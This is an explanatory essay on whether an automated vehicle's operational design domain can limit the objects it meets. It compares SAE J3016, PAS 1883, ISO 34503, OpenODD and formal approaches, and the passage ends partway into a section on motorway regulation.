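# Can an operational design domain limit which objects an automated vehicle meets?

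## Operational design domains and the idea of a closed set of objects

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving a vehicle on a sustained basis, without needing a human to steer, brake or watch the road. Manufacturers usually design an ADS for particular conditions, such as a mapped part of one city in daylight and without snow. Engineers call these conditions the system's operational design domain (ODD).

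Limits of this kind make driving easier. Some engineers also hope that a vehicle confined to a narrow enough ODD will meet only certain kinds of object, which someone could list in advance. A formal requirement on the vehicle's perception could then cover each item on the list. Whether an ODD can provide such a list depends first on what the term means, and the standard definition is looser than such a list would require.

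### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known in the industry as J3016. It sorts driving automation into six levels according to who does which part of the work. At Level 0 a human does all the driving. At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both, but the driver still watches the road and deals with whatever the system misses. From Level 3 upward the system performs the complete driving task, and only these systems are called ADS. A Level 3 system may ask a human to take over, while a Level 4 system has to manage without one inside its ODD. A Level 5 system has no ODD restrictions and can drive wherever, and in whatever conditions, a typically skilled human reasonably could.

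Object and event detection and response (OEDR), the part of driving most relevant here, covers detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events, then preparing and carrying out a response. SAE International accepts that a Level 1 or Level 2 system will be unable to recognise some events, because the driver is there to complete the OEDR. From Level 3, the system must complete it without relying on the driver, so it has to respond to a plastic crate in the lane even if its developers never considered crates.

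If a Level 4 vehicle leaves its ODD or a serious fault occurs, the ADS must be able to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC). This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle may stop in its lane, pull over to the shoulder or return to the depot.

A geofence, a mapped boundary outside which the system may not drive, is one of many kinds of ODD limit. One of SAE International's examples is a truck that operates only by day, collecting parts from a geofenced sea port and taking them along a prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Another is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A system functions as designed only when all its ODD conditions hold at once.

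An operational design domain (ODD) describes the conditions an automated vehicle is designed for. Engineers use the term operational domain (OD) for the real conditions where the vehicle drives, whether or not the design allowed for them. In its proposal for OpenODD, a language for machine-readable ODD descriptions, the automotive standards association ASAM warns against confusing the two. It says that they will differ in most cases and that, in practice, no ODD definition will cover every attribute or occurrence of the OD. A vehicle can therefore meet objects that nobody expected when the ODD was written.

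### What J3016 fixes and what it leaves open

SAE International defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a given system, or a feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". The definition describes these conditions as "including, but not limited to" environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and "the requisite presence or absence of certain traffic or roadway characteristics".

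The words "including, but not limited to" make the listed kinds of condition examples, so nobody can derive from them a complete list of what an ODD description must mention, let alone a complete set of objects. The British Standards Institution's vocabulary for automated vehicles separates the definition from the examples more clearly. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in that vocabulary, keeps only the operating conditions as the definition and moves everything from "including" onward into a note. Manufacturers who want an ordered list of attributes have to use other standards, chiefly the British PAS 1883 and the international ISO 34503. J3016 is a classification and imposes no requirements, so a manufacturer can follow it fully without naming any objects.

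The clause about presence or absence comes closer to what a closed list would need, since it lets a manufacturer make the absence of something, such as pedestrians, a condition of operation. But writing down that condition does not keep pedestrians away. SAE International's example of a very simple ODD is that of a people mover or airport shuttle on an enclosed course, a kind of Level 4 vehicle that has existed for decades. Physical barriers keep things off the track, and the ODD is only a description of their effect. On an open road, the same description would be an assumption about other people's behaviour.

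These wordings are still current. In March 2026 SAE International's catalogue listed the April 2021 edition and no successor. The ISO version of the same text, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), was still in its first edition in July 2026. A new edition is likely at some point, because the ISO version has had the status "to be revised" since June 2023 and the British catalogue lists the ISO/SAE text as under review. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) argue for one in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, saying that the taxonomy matches neither its users' understanding nor their needs, but they concede that a clearly better replacement is hard to propose.

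### Why anyone wants a finite list

A formal perception requirement contains a quantifier such as "every". An invented but typical example is that, for every type t on the list L, the system detects an object of type t within 80 metres with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. Without L, "every type" covers whatever the world contains, including types that nobody has named, for which no one can collect images or measure a detection rate. *Setting AI in context* (Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues, 2022) describes a requirement that depends on its surroundings as a pair consisting of the desired behaviour and the state of the surroundings in which the system must show it. The ODD is attractive because it might specify those surroundings and, with them, the list L.

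Testers also need the list to calculate coverage. A team that has tested its detector on 45 types of object can report 90 per cent coverage if the ODD holds 50 types, but it can't calculate a percentage if nobody knows how many types there are. ASAM collected requests from future users of OpenODD, including safety engineers who want to show how much of the total ODD the tested scenarios cover and to estimate the remaining risk from those they missed. People who label training data want to know how complete the data are relative to the ODD.

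According to ASAM, the context is open, so nobody can specify every aspect of it beforehand, and completeness can only be relative to a chosen reference. Coverage of 90 per cent then means 90 per cent of the reference, and does not measure how much of the street the reference captures.

The safety argument, the reasoned case that a vehicle is acceptably safe to put on the road, depends on the ODD. Heyn and colleagues write that a given level of safety is guaranteed only inside a clearly specified and tested ODD. The argument therefore has to state what it assumes about the surroundings, and a list of object types would be a convenient assumption. The researchers interviewed 13 people, most of them at suppliers and car manufacturers, about how they define the surroundings of a perception system that uses machine learning. All 13 accepted the SAE definition of the ODD but complained that the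 format of an ODD has no standard. In practice, according to the interviewees, developers do not always communicate assumptions about the surroundings as assumptions.

Two interviewees described opposite procedures. One starts from the intended use, looks for the conditions in which that use occurs, and arrives at the ODD. The other starts with an ODD, derives the uses from it, and adjusts the two until they agree. Thirteen interviews cannot show how common these practices are in the industry, but they make it hard to believe that the ordinary process of writing an ODD automatically produces a settled list of objects.

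### A closed world by assumption

In *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020) observe that road traffic is an open world, in which almost anything can happen at any time. They interpret the ODD, together with the matching strategies for OEDR, as "an attempt to convert the originally open world into an axiomatic closed world". This conversion rests on assumptions that the developers have ideally made explicit.

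"Axiomatic" here means that the closed world is an assumption, and whether real roads satisfy it has to be checked by measurement. The ODD's boundaries determine which objects and events the system has to account for. Nolte and colleagues take this idea from a remark by Koopman and Fratrik, two specialists in the safety of automated vehicles, that certain events may not apply if the ODD encompasses none of the objects they involve. For instance, if the ODD includes no street with tram tracks, the developers can leave out the case of a tram cutting across the vehicle's lane, along with all the related requirements and tests.

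Nolte and colleagues argue that a smaller ODD lowers the risk that comes from traffic itself but cannot remove it, because the assumptions about boundaries and responses stay uncertain and are "potentially invalid". They allow one possible exception, a design so conservative in its predictions and decisions that it would compromise mobility. They also conclude that a vehicle whose safety depends on ODD limits has to monitor how close it is to those limits and how likely it is to cross them.

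The argument is conceptual and includes no figures on how often such assumptions fail. It does distinguish the closed world as a premise of the design from the closed world as a description of the road, which may be false on any given day.

### Strict closure and reduced exposure

The hope that an ODD limits the objects a vehicle meets can stand for either of two claims, and they differ greatly in strength. Let C stand for the conditions of the ODD, and let L be a finite list of object types that the developers fixed before the vehicle went on the road. Strict closure is the claim that

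for every object x met while C holds, type(x) ∈ L.

Reduced exposure is about frequency. Let r be the number of objects met per kilometre whose type is not on L. The claim is that

r(while C holds) < r(while C does not hold).

The formal requirement needs strict closure, because a guarantee about every type on L covers every object on the road only if no other types appear there. A single counterexample refutes strict closure, and no amount of uneventful driving proves it. Reduced exposure requires only that counterexamples be rarer inside the ODD than outside, which can be tested with enough recorded kilometres from both. It means a lower rate of surprises, which is useful, but it cannot support a proof that quantifies over L.

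An empty bag illustrates the difference between strict closure and reduced exposure. In SAE International's example of remote assistance, a Level 4 vehicle stops because it detects something in its lane that appears too large to drive over. A remote human sees through the vehicle's cameras that it is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Now suppose that the ODD is a fenced motorway in dry weather and daylight, and that L contains vehicles, people, animals, traffic cones and lost tyres. If a bag blows across the carriageway, strict closure fails, because every condition in C still holds but the bag is not on L. Reduced exposure still holds if the vehicle would meet, for example, one off-list object every 1,000 kilometres on this motorway and one every 50 kilometres in town, a reduction by a factor of twenty.

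In SAE International's example, the vehicle stops for an object it has not identified, and nobody is hurt. Strict closure can therefore fail without causing an accident. But the example shows that a system that handles everything on L does not necessarily handle everything it will meet.

The obvious repair is to add bags to the list. That deals with bags, and leaves the developers waiting for the first mattress. They could also add a type called "other", which makes strict closure true at once and for good, but empties it. A detection rate for "other" would have to come from a sample of everything that is not a vehicle, a person, an animal, a cone or a tyre, and nobody knows how to draw that sample. (The formula also takes for granted that each object has a definite type, which is doubtful if ordinary words have what philosophers call open texture, the possibility that an unforeseen case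 leaves their application undecided.)

A subtler repair uses the clause in J3016 about absence. The developers add to C the condition that nothing outside L is present. Strict closure is now true by definition, because as soon as the bag appears, C no longer holds and the vehicle has left its ODD. But a Level 4 system has to respect its ODD limits while it drives, so it must now detect from its own sensor data that an object is not on the list, which is the kind of recognition the list was supposed to make unnecessary.

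## How ODD standards list objects and treat the ones they omit

Since 2020, standards bodies and industry groups have published vocabularies for describing an ODD. These include terms for other road users, so developers who need a finite list of object types can start from them. Engineers call such a vocabulary a taxonomy when it is ordered from general attributes, such as weather, to specific ones, such as rainfall. Whether a taxonomy can serve as the list L depends on how finely it divides objects and on how an ODD description built from it treats objects the taxonomy doesn't name.

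### Thirteen grades of wind and one entry for agents

The British Standards Institution (BSI) published *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) as PAS 1883. ISO and ASAM later drew on its taxonomy, which applies to Level 3 and Level 4 systems and sorts a vehicle's surroundings into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements.

The taxonomy describes scenery, meaning everything that does not move, in detail. It lists normal, compact, double, large and mini roundabouts, each with or without signals. A road surface can be icy, flooded, wet or subject to mirages, which may mislead sensors.

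The weather entries are even more precise. Wind has thirteen optional grades, from calm (at most 0.2 metres per second) to hurricane force (at least 32.7), with every boundary given to a tenth of a metre per second. Anyone setting a rainfall limit must give it in millimetres per hour and state the period and area over which they average, because rain can change within seconds and within tens of metres. An optional scale names grades of rainfall, from light rain (below 2.5 mm/h) to cloudburst (above 100 mm/h).

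Dynamic elements are the automated vehicle and the traffic around it. Traffic has five attributes: agent density, volume, flow rate, agent type, and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances and police cars. Under agent type, the taxonomy requires entries only for vulnerable road users and animals. A vulnerable road user is anyone more easily injured than a person in a car, lorry, bus or coach, and the examples are pedestrians, cyclists, horse riders, motorcyclists and people on mobility scooters. The taxonomy divides wind into grades that separate 8 from 11 metres per second, but it does not subdivide animals, so a hedgehog and a bull share one entry.

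This imbalance exists because the wind grades are the Beaufort scale, which meteorologists already had, while there is no such scale for objects on the road. Another reason is that Britain's Met Office sat on the steering group for PAS 1883.

There is even less on inanimate objects. Khastgir defines dynamic elements as all movable objects and actors, which would include a ladder that has fallen off a van, but none of the attributes listed under dynamic elements fits a ladder. The closest entries, both under scenery, are surface contamination, which may mean leaves, oil, mud or rocks, and a note that wind-blown debris can obstruct a lane.

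The worked examples in the annex to PAS 1883 give even less detail about objects. A sample checklist for motorways and other main roads has rows for lane width, gradient, surface and signs, but none for road users. A second example describes the ODD for the Capri project's off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. It limits wind to 15 m/s and rain to 10 mm/h, and the agent types it allows are vulnerable road users, animals and non-motorised agents. A gardener's van is none of these, and PAS 1883 has no rule for deciding whether the van is inside the ODD.

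Khastgir intended the taxonomy to be extensible, so users may add attributes where the existing ones do not adequately represent their surroundings. An ODD definition has to remain open to such additions. A developer could add ladders, for example, but could add only objects they had thought of.

BSI withdrew the 2020 edition on 25 March 2025, according to its catalogue. The successor, BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025), is a guide to the international standard ISO 34503, which the 2020 edition had helped to shape. The guide explains the grammar of ODD descriptions at greater length, adds examples and drops what the ISO text has replaced. China issued its own national standard, GB/T 45312-2025, in the same year.

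### Longer lists of objects

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the text of ISO 34503, keeps scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements as its top-level categories. Its clause on dynamic elements has one part for traffic agents and one for the automated vehicle itself. A dynamic element is again any "movable object or actor", but a traffic agent is "anyone who uses a road", including the pavement and other adjacent spaces. By these definitions, the ladder is a dynamic element but fits neither part of the clause, because it is neither a person using the road nor the automated vehicle.

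A lexicon from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry programme in the United States, has a heading that could cover the ladder. AVSC (2020) has one section for road users and another for "non-static roadside objects", and its references include a 2004 study of debris from vehicles. The consortium wrote the lexicon for fleets of Level 4 vehicles, says it is not a comprehensive list of what may constitute an ODD, and expects it to grow. The consortium also argues that no third party can determine a vehicle's complete ODD by testing, because the ODD depends on design decisions inside the company. An outside tester therefore cannot reliably identify the objects a manufacturer has left out of its description.

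*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019), by the safety specialists Koopman and Fratrik, divides objects much more finely than PAS 1883 does. Koopman and Fratrik compiled their list from their experience with a variety of autonomous vehicle projects. The temporary obstacles listed include landslides, washed-out bridges and downed power lines. The people listed include those who are malicious and those who do not know that the vehicle drives itself. Other road users include funeral processions, street dining, farm equipment, construction crews, draft animals and endangered species, and other moving objects include cargo spills and low-flying aircraft.

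Some of these entries describe what an object does rather than what it is. "Falling objects" covers a mattress, a roof tile or a branch while it is in the air. Once the mattress lands, it becomes a temporary obstacle. Such entries cover far more objects than a list of named types does, but they are harder to test against. A team can photograph a thousand motorcycles and measure a detection rate, but for "falling objects" it would first have to decide which objects to include and in what proportions.

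Koopman and Fratrik also treat objects separately from the ODD. They divide validation into four dimensions: the ODD, object and event detection and response (OEDR), the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and fault management. Terrain, weather and infrastructure fall under the ODD, and objects fall under OEDR. An ODD may put some objects out of scope, and they expect parts of the list not to apply to many vehicles with limited ODDs. But they warn against leaving out a combination of factors because it seems unlikely, since unlikely events happen often across a large fleet.

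They call their own list "almost certainly incomplete". Its purpose is to prevent avoidable surprises, in which one company's vehicle fails on something that another company already knew about. An incomplete list can do that, and a longer one does it better. Only a complete list would meet the formal requirement, though, and the extra length of this one is no evidence that it is closer to complete.

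### Inclusion, exclusion and condition

A taxonomy supplies only terms. To describe an ODD, a manufacturer has to combine them into statements that include or exclude something, sometimes under a condition. Khastgir gives a sample text that allows motorways, disallows minor roads, and makes an exception that disallows motorways in rain. A checklist with a yes or no beside each attribute may fail to express that exception, because the exception combines two attributes.

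ASAM's concept paper for OpenODD turns the same grammar into something close to program code. One of its two trial notations has the line "SUITABLE Motorway EXCEPT WHEN Rain". The user can define a word by measurements, for instance heavy rain as more than 5 mm/h with drops larger than 1 mm. The concept paper compares a finished description to a database query that selects, from all possible situations, those that meet the conditions. The selected situations make up the ODD. The language has to classify even an uncertain or fuzzy situation as either inside or outside the ODD.

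A statement about a general term also applies to every more specific term under it. If a manufacturer excludes junctions, it also excludes roundabouts. PAS 1883 has a similar rule for inclusion. Because Khastgir counts motorcyclists as vulnerable road users, a manufacturer that includes vulnerable road users to cover motorcycles has also undertaken to handle pedestrians and horse riders.

A vehicle and a place can be compared if they are described in a shared vocabulary. In ASAM's example, every kind of traffic except lorries is expected in a city, and a vehicle can handle every kind except cyclists. Cyclists may appear in the city, so the vehicle is not allowed to drive there in automated mode. The comparison shows this mismatch because both descriptions include the term "cyclist". If neither had a term for mobility scooters, the comparison would show no conflict over them, whether or not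 the vehicle could handle one.

### Two defaults for whatever goes unmentioned

Any real ODD description leaves most of the taxonomy unmentioned, so the language needs a rule for the rest. A permissive default allows whatever the description omits, and a restrictive default excludes it. An empty description therefore means that the vehicle can drive in every condition in the taxonomy under the first default and in none under the second.

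The choice between a permissive and a restrictive reading matters for descriptions already in use. *Defining Operational Domain and Specifying Operational Design Domains* (Shakeri, 2024) summarises the conditions for DRIVE PILOT, a Level 3 system from Mercedes-Benz. The driver can activate it only in heavy traffic, at up to 60 km/h, on stretches of autobahn with at least two visibly marked lanes and no tunnels. The driver must take over in heavy rain, snowstorms, heavy fog or adverse traffic conditions, and at construction sites. None of these conditions names a type of object, unless "traffic" counts as one. Under a permissive reading, the summary allows for a horse on the autobahn. A strictly restrictive reading would exclude even cars if the summary did not mention "heavy traffic".

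The usual argument for the restrictive default comes from *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2020), a paper from the British innovation centre Connected Places Catapult. SAE International's definition covers only what a system is "specifically designed" for, and nobody is likely to have designed a system for a feature that nobody foresaw, so unforeseen features belong outside the ODD. According to the paper, a permissive default leaves it unclear whether the vehicle may meet such a feature. ASAM quotes this argument and recommends that ODD authors consider the restrictive default for the whole description, but it keeps the permissive one available for wide ODDs.

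ASAM also covers things that are missing from the vocabulary, which it calls an ontology. This is a broader term than taxonomy, because an ontology can also record other relations between terms. A missing thing is outside the ODD under either default. If someone later adds a term for it, it stays outside under the restrictive default but moves inside under the permissive one. In ASAM's example, someone adds "cloudburst" to an ontology that has four grades of rainfall. A restrictive description that allows low and medium rain keeps its meaning, but a permissive description now admits cloudbursts unless its author revises it to exclude them.

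An edit to a shared vocabulary can therefore widen a manufacturer's claim about its vehicle even if the manufacturer changes nothing. Connected Places Catapult sensibly proposes tying each ODD description to a single version of the language and showing the user any change of meaning when the description moves to a newer version.

The restrictive default is the more honest of the two, because the manufacturer answers only for what it has named. For objects, though, it conflicts with another requirement. The same Catapult paper suggests that the ODD of a Level 4 vehicle should be "reasonable", meaning that it contains only conditions the vehicle can predict before it commits to entering them. Daylight on urban roads passes this test. An ODD that includes multi-lane highways but excludes other vehicles overtaking fails it, because another driver may overtake at any moment. An ODD without cyclists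 may pass if the vehicle keeps to roads with restricted access.

Loose objects raise the same problem as the overtaking car. A vehicle joining a motorway cannot predict whether something will fall off a lorry in the next ten miles. If the restrictive default excludes every unnamed object, the ODD depends on the kind of condition the paper calls unreasonable. For things that cannot form part of a reasonable ODD, the paper suggests attaching additional data to the test scenarios, so a mattress would appear in the tests without appearing in the ODD.

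### The ODD as a set

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, gives these ideas a mathematical form. The starting point is a set of attributes A₁ to Aₙ, each with a set of possible values, D₁ to Dₙ. The operational domain (OD) is the set of all combinations:

OD = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

If the attributes are road type (motorway, regional or rural) and time of day (day or night), the OD has six elements, one of which is (regional, day). A specification, Spec, is a finite collection of statements that compare an attribute with a value. The ODD consists of the elements of the OD that satisfy it:

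ODD = {o ∈ OD : Spec(o) is true}

Shakeri's example specification has three statements: the road type is motorway, no pedestrians are present, and the speed is below 60 km/h. The conditions around the vehicle at a given moment, its current operational domain (COD), form a single element of the OD. The vehicle is inside its ODD exactly when the specification is true of that element, and PAS 1883 requires the ADS to keep checking this while it drives.

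Shakeri points out that what the standards call an ODD taxonomy is a taxonomy of the operational domain (OD). It lists attributes that any road may have, whereas an ODD belongs to one system and changes when engineers change that system's sensors.

A specification that defines a set by constraints is permissive by default. If none of its statements mentions road type, every road type satisfies it. Shakeri calls this the permissive assumption. A restrictive default needs extra statements that rule out the remaining values, one by one or all together.

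The formalism represents objects only through true-or-false attributes such as "presence of pedestrian", so a list of n object types would need n such attributes. An object without an attribute does not change the combination of values. If the taxonomy has no attribute for loose objects, a motorway with a mattress in the middle lane is the same element of the OD as that motorway without the mattress. Spec returns the same result for both, and the choice of default makes no difference because there is no value for either default to act on.

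In the slides, Shakeri warns against building an OD by adding up all the CODs that vehicles have recorded. Such an OD would contain only what is known, and Shakeri asks, "What about unknowns?" The warning also applies to the product of attributes. The product includes combinations that no vehicle has met, such as a rural road at night in volcanic ash, but it combines only attributes that somebody chose beforehand. Shakeri grants that the choice depends on how much detail the designers want, and that new classes and attributes may emerge as the OD changes.

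### Complete relative to an ontology

ASAM treats completeness as relative to a reference because it distinguishes an ontology from a description that uses it. The ontology can never be exhaustive, a view that ASAM also finds in PAS 1883, but the description can be complete relative to the ontology, meaning that every term in the ontology falls either inside or outside the ODD. The defaults help to guarantee this by classifying all the terms that the description does not mention.

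ASAM advises authors to state numerical values whatever the default. In permissive mode, a description that omits lane width would allow every width in the ontology, including 1.5-metre lanes, which are barely wide enough for an ordinary car.

ISO likewise accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything in the place where the vehicle is to operate. It calls the conditions there the target operational domain. But it also says that one can generally expect the ODD of any system operating there to include all aspects of the target domain. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the second describes what a buyer should demand. ISO does allow the target domain to be larger than the ODD, and says that the system then needs measures to reduce the risk.

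ASAM released OpenODD 1.0 on 3 April 2025. Its data model defines a taxonomy's structure and how its parts connect, and the standard provides modular rules for including and excluding conditions. It also models the OD, the COD and the target domain. Users can write a description as a spreadsheet, in the text format YAML or in ASAM's language for test scenarios, and translate it between these formats. ASAM's summary of the release does not mention the global permissive and restrictive modes of the concept paper. Two companies that use OpenODD can exchange descriptions without retyping them, but the data model does not determine whether either company's taxonomy has a word for a ladder.

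### What a solver can prove about an ODD

Software can check a description written in a formal language. *VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates ODD and COD descriptions from YAML into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an SMT solver. An SMT solver determines whether any assignment of values makes a formula true, and the formula may include numbers and text.

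The tool can check whether the ODD contradicts itself. If one module requires a dry road and another requires rain, the solver reports that no situation can satisfy the ODD. The tool can also add a COD and check whether that situation lies within the ODD.

The running example is a parking assistant. It supports parking areas longer than 12 metres on a curve. It does not support areas that have a puddle or snow on them and are on the shoulder or partly in the vehicle's lane. Given a 13-metre area on a curve, covered in snow and on the shoulder, the solver finds that the formula cannot be true, so the situation is outside the ODD.

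Rafie and colleagues checked the translation with 145 unit tests. They also ran 10 to 5,000 situations against two ODDs, one with 6 variables and one with 1,000, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. This is useful for an ODD with 1,000 variables, where a human reviewer would probably miss some contradictions.

The proof concerns the relation between two texts. In the parking example, the surface is entered as free text, and the formula excludes only "puddle" and "snow_covered". If a user enters "diesel spill", neither exclusion applies, and the solver counts the situation as inside the ODD. The permissive default here is a by-product of how the formula is written.

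Missing information can have the same effect. The solver looks for an assignment that works, so if the COD left out the surface, the solver could set it to dry and the check would succeed, even though nobody had measured the surface. The user could prevent this by requiring a value for every variable in the description, but that rule would not cover variables the description lacks.

### A motorway in dry daylight

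An invented example illustrates the defaults. A manufacturer describes its ODD as a divided motorway, by day and without rain, with the agent types car, lorry, bus and motorcycle (the list L). The description uses the PAS 1883 taxonomy, extended with separate terms for these four vehicle types and for pedestrians. During one trip, the automated vehicle meets a mattress that has fallen from a roof rack, a driver on foot beside a broken-down car, and a roadworks machine of a model that went on sale last month.

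| Object | Term in the taxonomy | Permissive default | Restrictive default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver on foot | Pedestrian | Inside the ODD | Outside |
| Mattress | None | Outside until someone adds a term, then inside | Outside |
| Roadworks machine | Lorry, special vehicle or road works | Inside | Inside if it counts as a lorry, otherwise outside |

The driver on foot is the simplest case, because the taxonomy classes her as a pedestrian. Her stationary car is already covered, since PAS 1883 counts parked and stationary vehicles as traffic. The description does not mention pedestrians, so under the permissive default she is inside the ODD. The manufacturer has therefore claimed that its system can deal with people on foot on a motorway, although nobody at the company wrote that down and perhaps nobody tested it. In permissive mode, listing four agent types does not limit the ODD to those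 types. To keep pedestrians out of the ODD, the manufacturer would have had to exclude them by name.

Under the restrictive default, she is outside the ODD. The manufacturer may have thought this would rarely matter because Khastgir's definition of a motorway includes a ban on pedestrians, but a driver with a burst tyre can still get out of the car.

Three treatments of the permissive default give different answers about the mattress, for which the ontology has no term. ASAM's rule initially places it outside the ODD under both defaults. If the consortium that maintains the ontology later adds "lost load", the mattress falls inside every permissive description that refers to the updated version. The Catapult paper treats the mattress's status under the permissive default as unclear. In Shakeri's formalism, the mattress doesn't change the COD, which remains a dry motorway by day with cars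 on it, and the specification is still true.

Whether the roadworks machine falls inside the ODD depends on how an engineer classifies it. It has wheels and a cab, so one engineer may call it a lorry, which puts it inside the ODD under either default. Another may class it as a special vehicle, a category for which PAS 1883 gives ambulances and police cars as examples. A third may treat it as part of the road works, which the taxonomy lists under temporary road structures, in the scenery, where objects do not move. The description mentions neither special vehicles nor road works, so in the last two cases the permissive default includes the machine and the restrictive default excludes it.

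Strict closure is the claim that every object met inside the ODD is on L. Under the permissive default, this claim is false when the driver steps out of her car, because she is inside the ODD but not on L. Under the restrictive default, it is true by definition, as it would be if the ODD explicitly required that nothing outside L be present. But the mattress is still in the middle lane, and a Level 4 system that has just left its ODD must reach a minimal risk condition without hitting it.

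A manufacturer that uses the restrictive default has not claimed that its system can drive among pedestrians, and a regulator who reads the description will know to ask what happens when a pedestrian appears. Under the permissive default, the regulator might mistake the four listed agent types for the complete list and never ask.

### Adding probabilities to the list

All of these methods sort conditions into those inside the ODD and those outside it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, technical report, 22 September 2026) adds how often each condition occurs. Its "probabilistically extended ontology" combines an ontology that divides the ODD into cells with a probability distribution over those cells. The report's extended example is an automatic train.

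Wiesbrock adds probabilities because a test of a machine-learning system yields only statistics. Suppose a classifier recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure an accuracy of 94 per cent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86 per cent. Wiesbrock gives a ratio of 3 dogs to 4 cats for Germany, at which the accuracy would be 90.7 per cent. Both testers covered every type on the list, but their results are misleading because neither sample matched the proportions where the system will operate.

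A full table of probabilities for a complex ODD would be unmanageable, since the chance of snow depends on the season, the chance of a slippery track depends on the snow, and so on. Wiesbrock therefore asks the modeller for the overall frequency of each attribute and a function describing each dependency. Algorithms then complete the model. Testers can draw representative cases from it and calculate how many they need for a given quality target.

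This makes coverage an estimate of how the system performs on the mixture of types it will meet, rather than a count such as 45 of 50 types tested. It is better for estimating average performance, and the model could also include an estimate of how often unlisted objects appear, if someone measured that from recorded driving. But the model assigns probabilities to the cells that the ontology defines. If the ontology has no term for a mattress, the mattress has no probability of its own, and the model treats a motorway with a mattress on it as an ordinary motorway.

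Even when the ontology has a term for a rare type of object, a representative sample reveals little about it. Suppose that the system on the motorway detects 99.9 per cent of vehicles but only 60 per cent of mattresses, and that one object in 100,000 is a mattress. The mattresses lower the overall detection rate from 99.9 to 99.8996 per cent, a difference that no practical test would pick up. A representative sample of 10,000 objects would contain an average of only 0.1 mattresses. The system would pass a requirement on the average detection rate but fail one that applies "for every type on L", because of the mattresses. Once the ontology has an entry for mattresses, engineers can get round the sampling problem by testing them separately and weighting the result by their frequency.

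## What limits on place, road type and conditions do to the objects met

An ODD limit can exclude an object only if something else keeps that object off the road, such as a law that bans cyclists, a fence, the distance to the nearest farm, or people's habit of staying indoors in the rain. Some of these barriers are stronger than others, so two limits that look alike in a checklist can have very different effects on what a vehicle meets.

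*First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), by DGITM, the French government's transport directorate, lists road type, speed limit, pavements and separation from adjacent roads among the attributes of an ODD. It calls them "proxies" for exposure to traffic hazards. A proxy is an easily observed sign of something harder to measure. For example, anyone can look up whether a road is a motorway, but counting the people who walk on it would take months. A map would still show the road as a motorway even if people could get onto it through a hole in the fence.

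DGITM also proposes leaving traffic hazards out of the ODD description, whereas a formal perception requirement would need them included. French law expects a highly automated vehicle to respond to any traffic hazard inside its ODD without asking the driver to take over during a manoeuvre. If the ODD included only some hazards, DGITM argues, the same system would be highly automated for those and partially automated for the rest, and the driver would have to know which were which. Companies also have a reason to keep such a list private, because it would reveal what their systems can detect, which DGITM considers probably the most sensitive industrial secret involved. DGITM prefers to deal with hazards in the test scenarios, where it thinks minimum lists of events that lead to collisions would be useful.

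### What a geofence removes

A geofence comes closer than any other limit available on public roads to giving developers a finite list of the objects a vehicle can meet. Connected Places Catapult reports that developers expect early Level 4 vehicles to keep to a defined area, which may be one route, a set of individually assessed roads or an entire city. Any road feature that does not occur inside the boundary is outside the ODD. Developers can drive down every street to confirm that there are no level crossings, fords or tram tracks, and if there are no tracks, they can also rule out trams.

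Distance keeps other objects away, though less reliably. Combine harvesters are rare in city centres because the fields are far away, and a vehicle confined to central London has little chance of meeting an elk, although an animal could still arrive by lorry. The Catapult's paper uses animals to show how awkward it becomes to list the objects a vehicle may meet, with separate entries for animals commonly found on British and on Swedish roads. According to the paper, if the people who write ODD descriptions compile the lists themselves, an outside reviewer can't assume that "animals commonly found on UK roads" includes every relevant animal.

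Some fixed places attract moving objects. DGITM counts schools, sports centres, car parks and delivery areas among the generators of collision hazards. A developer can leave a school's street outside the boundary so that the vehicle avoids the crowd at the gate when school ends, but it can still meet the children as they walk home through streets inside the boundary.

Connected Places Catapult concludes that a geofence is necessary but not enough to define an ODD. A geofence describes only physical infrastructure, not changing conditions such as weather and roadworks. It is also hard to combine with other limits, since even "no rural roads at night" needs one map for the day and another for the night. An ODD defined only by a boundary also changes whenever the road network inside it changes, even if nobody edits the description. The paper recommends stating which changes to the network are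 allowed and treating any other change as a departure from the ODD.

That recommendation works for a new roundabout, which the highway authority plans and announces, but not for a skip that a builder leaves at the kerb overnight.

Developers might try to cover road users by adding the rules of the road to the map. According to the Catapult's paper, rules imply certain behaviour but do not guarantee it. A vehicle that operates only in pedestrianised areas is unlikely to meet anyone travelling at motorway speed, and a developer may reasonably build that prediction into the ODD. Developers could instead state directly which behaviour the system can handle, but then somebody has to work out which roads that behaviour occurs on. The paper suggests that an ODD description may need both, because neither can be reliably inferred from the other.

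The absence of trams easily meets the paper's test of a "reasonable" ODD, but the absence of cyclists from an ordinary street does not. A developer can still predict that few cyclists will use a steep street with no cycle lane, but this is a prediction about how often cyclists appear, so meeting one does not make it wrong.

### Pedestrian dummies for a road without pedestrians

Motorways are a good test of how much a road type can exclude, because both law and construction keep people off them. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs the approval of automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed for long periods without driver input. A driver can activate such a system only on roads that prohibit pedestrians and cyclists, physically separate the two directions of traffic, and are designed to prevent other vehicles from cutting across. Britain's Vehicle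 Certification Agency calls these "motorway-type roads" in *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

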